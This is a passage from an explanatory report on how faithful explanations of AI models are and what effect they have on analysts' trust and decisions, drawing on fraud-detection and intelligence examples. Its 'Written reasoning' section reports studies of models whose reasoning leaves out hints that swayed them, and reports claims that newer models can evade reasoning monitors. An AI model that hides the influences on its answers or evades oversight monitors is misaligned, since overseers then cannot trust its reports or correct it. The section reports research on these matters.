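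Failure rates also depend on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness test in 6% of cases on California housing data. On wine-quality data, which had 11 correlated chemical features, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. Both methods did far better than random explanations on both datasets. A bank's data also contain many overlapping features, so it should run such tests on its own payments before relying on published results.

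### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. The data scientists cared most about whether two explanations named the same top features, put them in the same order, and gave them the same direction. Almost none expected the numbers to match.

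The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is:

feature agreement = number of features that appear in both top-k lists / k

Suppose that for the £4,800 transfer, LIME lists the payee, the hour and the amount, while SHAP lists the payee, the amount and the device. The two lists share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only the payee has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.33.

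Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. With a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. With news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. With images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both divided pictures into the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that rate single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

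The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two explanations can differ without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many methods compute different quantities. In the earlier example of a transfer from a new device to an overseas payee, LIME gave each feature 0.30 and SHAP gave each 0.25, and both were correct by their own definitions. The article recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and make the same comparisons. If they do, a remaining disagreement is more likely to reveal an error.

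An analyst with 200 alerts to clear cannot investigate such differences. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that a reader of an explanation cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact. It makes more sense for the bank's developers to choose and test one method than to show the analyst two lists and let her pick.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. That could spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can give the same wrong explanation.

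### Image explanations and random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. A satellite-image analyst might see a map that outlines an aircraft and conclude that the model recognised the aircraft.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A faithful map should change greatly under this test. The maps from Gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed. These last maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

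In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise the wrong answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels. With some other methods, the map's values changed, but a person looking at it could easily have missed the difference.

Later work weakened the case against particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave visibly different maps for a model with random weights. The test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image model, whose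 maps changed substantially, as the test requires.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it highlights the right pixels. But the experiments give a good reason not to judge a map by its appearance, since an outline of an aircraft looks convincing whether or not the model used the aircraft.

### The model and the world

A faithful explanation can still mislead a reader who takes it as a fact about the world. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, their SHAP explanations ranked the features very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Explanations differed most between models of different types. Two models both rated one defendant as high-risk, but one explanation gave previous convictions as the main reason and the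 other gave age.

This is a preprint by a single author, and the models agreed on their final classifications but not necessarily on their scores. Still, the result is unsurprising, because models can reach the same answer in different ways. Both explanations may be faithful to their respective models.

Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers made this mistake, for example by treating an explanation as evidence of what customers prefer. In leading journals, the figure was 16.1%.

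To find out how much this matters, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets in which they knew exactly how each feature affected the outcome. They trained the best model they could for each dataset and compared its explanations with the true effects. On average, SHAP and LIME did well at identifying the direction of each feature's effect and the order of importance. But they did badly on some datasets, and in the worst cases LIME gave the right direction only about half the time, no better than guessing.

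These errors occurred even when the model was highly accurate. For one dataset, the researchers trained ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of each other. A feature that ranked first in one model's explanation ranked 11th out of 20 in another's. Correlation between features was the main cause of such errors.

The bank's device and network data overlap, so SHAP may correctly show that the model depends on the device without proving that the device matters more to fraud than the network does. The bank could check by training several good models and comparing their explanations. In the simulations, agreement among models was a good guide to whether the features were ranked correctly, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP, but a much weaker guide to the direction of their effects, at 0.33.

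### Written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning can also be plausible without being faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that an expert favoured that answer, or information in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

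*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. All except DeepSeek-R1, which he included for comparison, were newer or previously untested. Across 498 questions, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The type of training predicted this share better than the size of the model did.

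The type of hint also made a difference, and hints that appealed to the user's opinion were mentioned in the reasoning in only 53.9% of cases. If an analyst tells a model that her director believes a ship carried missile parts, the model may follow the director's view and write a justification that cites only port records. She can test for this by asking again without the remark. If the answer changes, the remark influenced it, even if the reasoning didn't mention it.

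Young also searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. A reader who sees only the answer would miss most of them. These percentages are approximate, because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

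Developers are also interested in monitorability, which is how well someone can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Reasoning that unfaithfully omits some influences on an answer can still help a monitor by revealing a harmful plan. In September 2026, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack. OpenAI added in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this came from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

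In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. One reason is that better models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. The researchers relied on indirect measures, which they call imperfect. Still, an analyst should not expect a newer model's reasoning to be a more complete record of how it reached its answer.

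### Cited sources

An analyst can check a citation without understanding the model's computation, but she needs to know how often citations support the text. Liu, Zhang and Liang measured this in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) by having human judges read answers from four search tools that used language models. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

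A later study by Wu and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested answers to medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The researchers checked the statements with a language model, which agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

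Both studies tested systems that are now old, and neither used intelligence reports or payment records. Current tools may do better. An agency can test its own system by having someone check a hundred sentences from its drafts against their sources. The checker should look for sentences that the sources support only in part, sentences stated with more certainty than the sources justify, and sentences that the sources don't support at all.

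A citation can also be accurate but unfaithful, because a system may write a sentence first and then find a source for it. For an assessment, whether the source supports the sentence matters more than whether the system used it to write the sentence.

### When an approximate explanation is good enough

Approximate explanations can be useful despite Rudin's objection that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. An analyst has to decide which facts to check first. If an explanation named the most important fact in four alerts out of five, it would save her time even though it misled her about the fifth. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues likewise recommend using them to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

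An approximate explanation is reasonable to use under these conditions:

- Someone has measured its faithfulness on cases like the analyst's, with a test that suits her purpose.
- The screen warns her when the approximation is poor, for instance when LIME's simple model fits the nearby variants badly.
- She verifies the facts it names before she acts on them.
- A wrong explanation costs little, such as an unnecessary phone call.

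These conditions are harder to meet when someone needs the explanation itself. American lenders must send rejected loan applicants a notice giving the principal reasons for the refusal. If an approximate explanation names the wrong reason, an applicant may spend a year correcting something that did not affect the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined one American bank's proposed method for choosing these reasons. They found that the purpose of the notices justified some of the method's assumptions about faithfulness but did not settle others.

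An approximate explanation also can't show that a model didn't use a piece of information. Suppose an intelligence service discovers that an informant was lying, and an analyst needs to know whether a model's warning about a ship depended on the informant's reports. The warning may have depended on them even if they don't appear in the explanation. To find out, someone has to run the model again without the reports.

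## Does transparency make analysts trust the machine?

An unfaithful explanation can still raise an analyst's trust in a model, so an organisation can gain trust it has not earned. But organisations have good reason to care whether analysts trust their tools. According to MITRE (2024), an American non-profit that does research for the government, people work around or refuse to use a tool they distrust, however well it performs.

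### Purpose, process and performance

The definition of trust given earlier comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See. They argued that trust in a machine depends on three kinds of information, which Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, summarise as follows:

- **purpose**, or why its developers built it;
- **process**, or how it performs its task;
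- **performance**, or how well it does so.

Suppose the fictional bank built its model to detect payments by criminals who have taken over a customer's account. An analyst who knows this purpose won't rely on a low score when she suspects a swindler has talked the real customer into paying. Process covers how the model turns the age of the payee, the amount and other facts into a score. Performance includes the model's record of catching 90 in 100 frauds, and its weaker record on business accounts.

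LIME, SHAP and similar explanation methods mostly give information about a model's process, while a model card covers its purpose and performance. Explanation methods have had mixed effects on trust, and Cohen and colleagues think this is partly because the methods address only one of the things that affect trust.

### How researchers measure trust

Many researchers measure trust with questionnaires. A common one, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), asks people to rate their agreement with 12 statements about a machine from 1 to 7. Another, by Chancey and colleagues (2017), has 15 statements and gives separate scores for purpose, process and performance. Only the first includes unfavourable statements as well as favourable ones. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) used both questionnaires in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* and got somewhat different results,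 and they suspect this difference in wording was the cause.

Because trust and reliance can differ, other researchers observe how far people change their minds after they see a machine's answer. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, used a standard measure of this kind:

weight of advice = (initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI's prediction)

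Suppose the analyst first thinks the £4,800 transfer has a 33% chance of being fraudulent. She then sees the model's score of 0.83 and settles on 73%. Her weight of advice is (0.33 − 0.73) / (0.33 − 0.83), or 0.8. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the model's. A value below 0 means a person moved away from the model's prediction, and one above 1 means they went past it.

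Ahn and colleagues call this "behavioural trust", but strictly it measures reliance. The measure works badly when a person already agrees with the machine, so they left out cases where the two predictions differed by less than 15 percentage points. It also doesn't show whether the person was right to change their prediction. If the transfer turns out to be honest, the analyst who went from 33% to 73% relied heavily on the model and ended up further from the truth.

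Researchers can instead count how often people follow correct outputs and override wrong ones. This measure is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it depends on the machine's accuracy as well as the person's behaviour. Ahn and colleagues chose the weight of advice to keep the two apart, and measured accuracy separately.

### Incidents from intelligence work

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) studied trust outside the laboratory by asking intelligence professionals to recall an incident in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in gaining or losing trust. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so trust seldom depended on explainability alone.

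The CIMSEC article by Dorton and Harper reported early results from nine naval incidents. Four participants gained trust and five lost it. Explainability played a part in eight of the nine incidents, including all five losses, and the tool's usefulness played a part in six. Errors and false alarms contributed to three of the losses but to none of the gains. Endorsement by colleagues contributed to two of the four gains and to none of the losses.

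An analyst can lose her own credibility by passing on an output she doesn't understand. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aerial threat that could not have been there, not knowing that the system automatically classified each contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out. The officer who received the report lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain it. One sentence of documentation about the classification setting might have prevented the mistake.

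These incidents show what experienced people consider important, but they are weak evidence about what causes trust. Participants reconstructed their reasons from memory, and nobody compared the same tool with and without an explanation. The naval study also used "explainability" broadly, to cover any understanding of what a tool does and why, including an operator's own knowledge of the underlying algorithm. So the results don't show that a list of SHAP values on the screen would have had the same effect.

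Other people's dealings with a tool also affected trust. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) analysed the same dataset of 30 incidents and found 27 examples of this, 17 of which concerned events before the participant had used the tool. In ten cases, participants gained or lost trust depending on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the tool. Seven cases concerned the people who had labelled or entered the data. One participant distrusted a model because inexperienced analysts had labelled its training data and had not been free to answer "I don't know".

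Most of these reasons are sensible, because poor labels usually make a worse model. Dorton accepts that some may simply be signs of a performance problem. In four other cases, people who weren't using the tool confirmed or disputed its output, which is better evidence still if they reached their conclusions independently. A colleague's endorsement is weaker evidence unless the colleague has checked the tool's results. An organisation that wants analysts to judge a tool well should therefore tell them who labelled its data and who tested it, as well as how it calculates an answer.

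Hughes and colleagues report that senior officials in the tabletop exercise described earlier wanted corroboration they could interpret, and suggested open-source and secret intelligence. This request would be reasonable even if the model had been fully explained.

Detail can also increase trust for the wrong reason, because readers may respond to the length of a description rather than to what it reveals about the tool's quality. A government interviewee told Hughes and colleagues that decision-makers who received detailed information about a particular tool might give it more weight and neglect other sources.

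### A scorecard for AI tools

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is one attempt to make AI tools trustworthy by professional standards. Blasch and colleagues based its nine criteria on the American rules of analytical tradecraft, with one criterion for each rule. The criteria include the quality of sources, the treatment of uncertainty, accuracy and visual presentation.

An evaluator rates the tool on each criterion from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). For example, a tool that summarises reports might earn a "good" rating for distinguishing data from conclusions if it states how many reports it used, links to them and documents the assumptions behind its data and model.

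Salehi and colleagues recruited 177 professionals to test whether people trust tools that score well. They built two versions of each of two tools, a fuller one designed to do well on all nine criteria and a basic one designed to do badly. They then randomly assigned each participant to one version.

The first tool compared faces. After six exclusions, 146 airport security officers judged whether 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Half the pairs were difficult, and many of those showed siblings. The officers made their own decision, saw the tool's answer and could then change their minds. The basic version gave only the answer. The fuller version added a confidence score, the probability of each possible answer, and details of the people in its training photographs. It also warned officers about expired identity documents and possibly altered photographs.

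The second tool grouped and summarised documents. The 23 intelligence analysts who completed this experiment had about an hour to identify the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. Only the fuller version of the tool let them read the original documents and see how the topics were related.

Participants used a scale from 1 to 4 for each criterion, so the total could range from 9 to 36. The average results were:

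| | Faces: fuller version | Faces: basic version | Documents: fuller version | Documents: basic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorecard total** | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| **Trust, 12-item questionnaire** | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| **Trust, 15-item questionnaire** | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| **Joint performance** | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |
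| **Average response time** | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 274 seconds | 214 seconds |

The fuller versions clearly scored higher on the scorecard, but the evidence on trust was more mixed. For the face tool, the difference in trust was statistically significant on the 12-item questionnaire but not on the 15-item one. For the document tool, neither overall trust score differed significantly, although analysts with the fuller version gave much higher ratings for purpose (4.09 against 2.77).

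Neither tool produced a significant difference in joint performance. Officers with the fuller face tool spent about two seconds longer on each pair, with no clear gain in accuracy. Reports written with the fuller document tool scored slightly lower on average, but the groups of 11 and 12 analysts were too small for this to be strong evidence.

People who gave a tool high scorecard ratings also tended to trust it. Among the officers, the ratings accounted for 31% to 37% of the variation in trust, depending on the questionnaire. But they completed the scorecard and the trust questionnaires in the same session, so anyone who liked the tool could have rated it generously on everything.

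The comparison between versions is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to them. However, the versions that disclosed more also had more functions, such as detecting expired documents. An officer has good reason to value that function whether or not she understands the tool's face matching. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of transparency on trust from the effect of the extra functions.

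Higher trust in the face tool did not bring better decisions. Trusting a tool more helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, unless the user can tell the cases apart. This tool was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones, or roughly 78% overall, so the officers who used it did about as well as the tool would have done alone. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether people's trust matched the tool's performance. Cohen and colleagues similarly report that, in many studies, explanations made systems seem more trustworthy without making people's decisions much better.

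Cohen and colleagues also recommend that developers set target scorecard ratings before they build a tool. This is a practical way to make them plan for sources, uncertainty and alternatives. But a high total is poor evidence that the finished tool works, because accuracy is only one of nine criteria. On the original scale, a tool could earn 24 of the 27 points with the lowest rating for accuracy.

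### Explanations and feedback on results

In the wider literature, people tend to trust explainable systems more, but the relationship is not strong. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation. Hancock and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a robot's performance was among the strongest influences on trust in it. Neither result shows whether the trust was justified.

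Ahn and colleagues compared explanations with feedback about outcomes. In two online experiments with 1,511 people, participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether each couple would want a second date. They then saw the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their own. Some participants also saw an explanation, either a global one from SHAP or a local one from LIME. In half of the conditions, participants received feedback, learning what each couple had decided before they moved on to the next.

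Feedback increased reliance on the model by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four estimated effects of explanations were smaller, between about 0.09 and 0.15. Only one was statistically significant, and that result depended on which cases the researchers left out. They had predicted that both kinds of explanation would increase trust. A small positive effect is still plausible, since all four estimates were positive.

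Earlier experiments also had conflicting results. Ahn and colleagues cite one in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, another in which people were no more likely to follow a model's predictions when the model was readable, and a third in which some explanations helped only people who knew something about the subject. The third result is a reason for caution in applying the speed-dating experiments to analysts. An experienced fraud analyst can check an explanation against what she knows about fraud, but a stranger has little basis for judging why two people might want a second date.

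Feedback is information about performance, so its larger effect fits Lee and See's account. But it significantly improved predictions in only one of the two experiments, and by less than it increased reliance. It also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of predictions that overshot the model's rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved in the opposite direction rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had followed the model and then learned that their own first guess was better often went against its next prediction.

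People who moved their estimates past the model's prediction, up to twice as far as they needed to match it, still became more accurate on average. The benefit shrank only when they moved further than that. Moving away from the prediction was more clearly harmful.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probabilistic model is accurate. At the bank, 17 in 100 transfers with a calibrated score of 0.83 are honest. If an analyst holds one of them, hears an angry customer explain it and then ignores the next high score, she has drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate feedback. A monthly record of how many transfers at each score turned out to be fraudulent would probably help her more than individual results. An intelligence analyst may have no such record, and so depends more on explanations and corroboration.

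### Global and local explanations

Ahn and colleagues found no significant difference between global and local explanations in their effect on reliance. Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, also compared the two, but measured how well computer scientists understood a system that recommended research papers, not how much they trusted it. The global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to a user's recommendations. The local one gave two to four terms to explain why the system had recommended a particular paper.

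In the first experiment, with 30 researchers, people who had both local and global explanations felt more able to say how the system should improve than people who had only one type. But this difference was no longer significant after Radensky and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten or rarely used the local explanations, while only one said this about the global explanation. The screen layout may explain this.

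In a second experiment with another 30 researchers, neither kind of explanation was significantly better for spotting irrelevant recommendations or predicting which relevant papers the system would rank too low. On one of the two topics, participants with both explanations took longer to identify irrelevant papers than participants with only one. A follow-up study did not confirm that either kind had an advantage.

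These experiments are too small to settle which explanation an analyst should have, and a research paper's title and abstract already reveal most of what a reader needs to judge its relevance, while a fraud alert is less self-explanatory. The experiments do show that a second explanation takes time to read and may not help. Radensky and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones, so new and experienced analysts may prefer different explanations, though the ones they prefer may not be the ones that help them judge the machine.

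### When is more trust an improvement?

Suppose the bank gives its analyst more information about the model, and she then follows 90 of every 100 recommendations instead of 70. She relies on the model more, but her decisions improve only if most of the 20 recommendations she would previously have overridden are correct. If 15 are correct, she makes 10 more correct decisions than before, and if only five are, she makes 10 fewer.

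When both kinds of mistake do equal harm, an analyst benefits from following additional recommendations if more than half of them are correct. That share must be higher when a mistake would be more serious, such as releasing money to a criminal. An analyst who trusts the model more because of its good average record could easily fall below the required share on unusual payments.

A rise in an analyst's trust is an improvement when it comes from evidence that would have lowered her trust in a worse model. Test results on similar cases, independent confirmations, and reasons she has checked against the facts all meet that condition. An attractive chart or a long technical description may not, because a supplier can provide either for a bad model.

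Before introducing a new screen, a bank could test this by showing one group of analysts the screen with its usual model and another group the same screen with a deliberately weakened model. If both groups trusted what they saw equally, the screen would be increasing trust without helping analysts tell a good model from a weak one. Neither Salehi and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues varied the quality of the model, so their experiments show that trust can rise but not that it rises in the right cases.

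Less trust can also be an improvement. A model card that shows the model performs worse on business accounts should make the analyst less confident in a low score for one. A manager who judged the card by a trust questionnaire might think it had failed. Hughes and colleagues recommend training officials in order to "build their trust" in AI-enriched assessments, but good training would make them trust a weak system less.

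One signals intelligence collector in the naval study had learned to trust a tool for one task but not another. The collector knew that the tool was good at drawing attention to signals a person might have missed but poor at classifying them, and so used it for alerts and did not depend on its classifications.

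## Do explanations help analysts make better decisions?

An analyst can trust a machine more, and feel surer of her own judgement, without being right more often. Researchers need cases with known outcomes and more than one comparison to find out whether explanations improve her decisions.

### What to compare

Suppose an analyst at the fictional bank reviews 100 doubtful transfers with the machine's recommendations and explanations, and gets 82 right. To judge that result, the bank needs three other figures:

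- the analyst alone, say 72 right;
- the machine alone, say 80 right;
- the analyst with the recommendations but no explanations, say 81 right.

On these figures, the analyst and the machine do slightly better together than either does alone, but nearly all of her improvement comes from the recommendations. A study that compared only the 72 with the 82 would wrongly attribute her improvement to the explanations.

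In a 2018 experiment, five anaesthetists got better at predicting dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Nobody tested them with the prediction alone, so the experiment is good evidence that the model helped, but not that SHAP did. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe et al., 2022) reports this flaw in earlier research.

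Researchers also test explanations on substitutes for the real task, such as asking people to predict what a model will do. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting the model's output did not show whether the explanations would help people make actual decisions.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy can stay the same while an analyst gets better at accepting correct advice and worse at rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure these two abilities. The traditional method uses only the machine's advice and the person's final answer. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. But under this method, an analyst who accepts correct advice is counted as relying appropriately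 even if she would have reached the right answer without the machine.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that avoid this problem by recording the person's judgement before the advice appears. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which amount to:

relative AI reliance = cases corrected after correct advice / cases where the first judgement was wrong and the advice was correct

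relative self-reliance = cases kept correct despite wrong advice / cases where the first judgement was correct and the advice was wrong

Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The bank's 100 transfers might divide up like this:

| First judgement | Machine's advice | Transfers | Finally right, no explanation | Finally right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
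| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **81** | **82** |

Without explanations, the analyst's relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.60, and her relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 0.75. With explanations, the figures are 0.80 and 0.50. She gets one more transfer right overall, but she now follows the machine's wrong advice in half of the cases where her own first judgment was right. If the machine's mistakes are mostly missed frauds, the bank may lose money by showing her the explanations.

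*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. People who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only a list of features, but their relative self-reliance was between 1% and 25% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. A bank that shows its analysts similar past cases should therefore measure both kinds of reliance.

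Neither ratio counts cases in which the analyst's first judgement agrees with the machine's advice. For example, an analyst and the machine might both be right, but an absurd explanation might lead her to change her answer. A third method, from Cabitza and colleagues, counts such cases, but only two of the 22 experiments used it.

The review also shows that little of this research involves professionals. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments, and seven experiments used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

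### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments tested professionals on their own work, with the model that a large online retailer actually used. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three fraud analysts to approve or decline 1,300 past payments about which the model had been unsure. The analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone and 200 with the model's score as well. They then judged 900 with the data, the score and an explanation, 300 for each of three methods. These were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The results were:

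| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. The explanations seem to have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but none differed significantly from the score alone. The researchers chose sample sizes large enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

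The experiment also had an artificial fraud rate of 50%, so tossing a coin would have been about as accurate as the analysts were with the score. They approved more than three-quarters of the payments in that condition, which suggests that they expected far less fraud than there was.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but made it more like their normal work. They made these changes:

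- They kept the true fraud rate for this group of payments, 15%.
- They let analysts refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work.
- They measured the money lost through wrong decisions as well as accuracy.
- They used 500 payments in each of seven conditions.
- They added two kinds of worthless explanation, one listing features at random and one listing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of payment.
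- They interviewed the analysts afterwards.

Their measure of lost money, which they call percent dollar regret, treats a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the payment. Declining an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may give up on the purchase or never return. An honest customer is worth four times the payment, counting future purchases. With these values, the formula is:

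share of revenue lost = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of honest payments declined) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

The results were:

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Referred | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
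| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. It did not significantly reduce the money lost, because the analysts declined fewer honest payments but caught about the same share of frauds. The average time includes a ten-minute penalty for each referral, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment came from fewer referrals and about six from quicker decisions.

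Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve any measure. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 15 seconds per payment. Analysts who saw random features or irrelevant details did about as well as those who saw genuine explanations.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure here, because approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition. The LIME condition had both the highest accuracy and the largest loss, although its loss did not differ significantly from the loss with the score alone.

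The share of frauds caught was about ten percentage points lower with each genuine explanation than with the score alone. A real drop of that size would be serious, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds and the differences were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.

The analysts said they were certain of their decisions 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, but they did not refer significantly fewer payments to senior colleagues. They rated the information on the screen much lower when it included the worthless explanations, yet their decisions hardly changed.

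The score raised accuracy in one experiment and lowered it in the other. The change in fraud rate is a likely reason, but several other things also changed, so the cause is uncertain. In both experiments, the score saved time, and adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions beyond what the score achieved.

### How far the fraud results apply

Three analysts are too few to represent a profession, although no others were available for that job. The payments were also difficult for the model. An explanation may be more useful when the model is confident but wrong, for example because of a clerical error.

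The order of the conditions is another weakness. In both experiments the analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the score and finally with explanations, so practice may account for some of the differences. In the second experiment, the analysts saw SHAP explanations first and explanations based on random features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had by then learned to ignore explanations, which would explain why they were faster with random features than with SHAP.

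Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that this is a common problem. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they got used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of a tool into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

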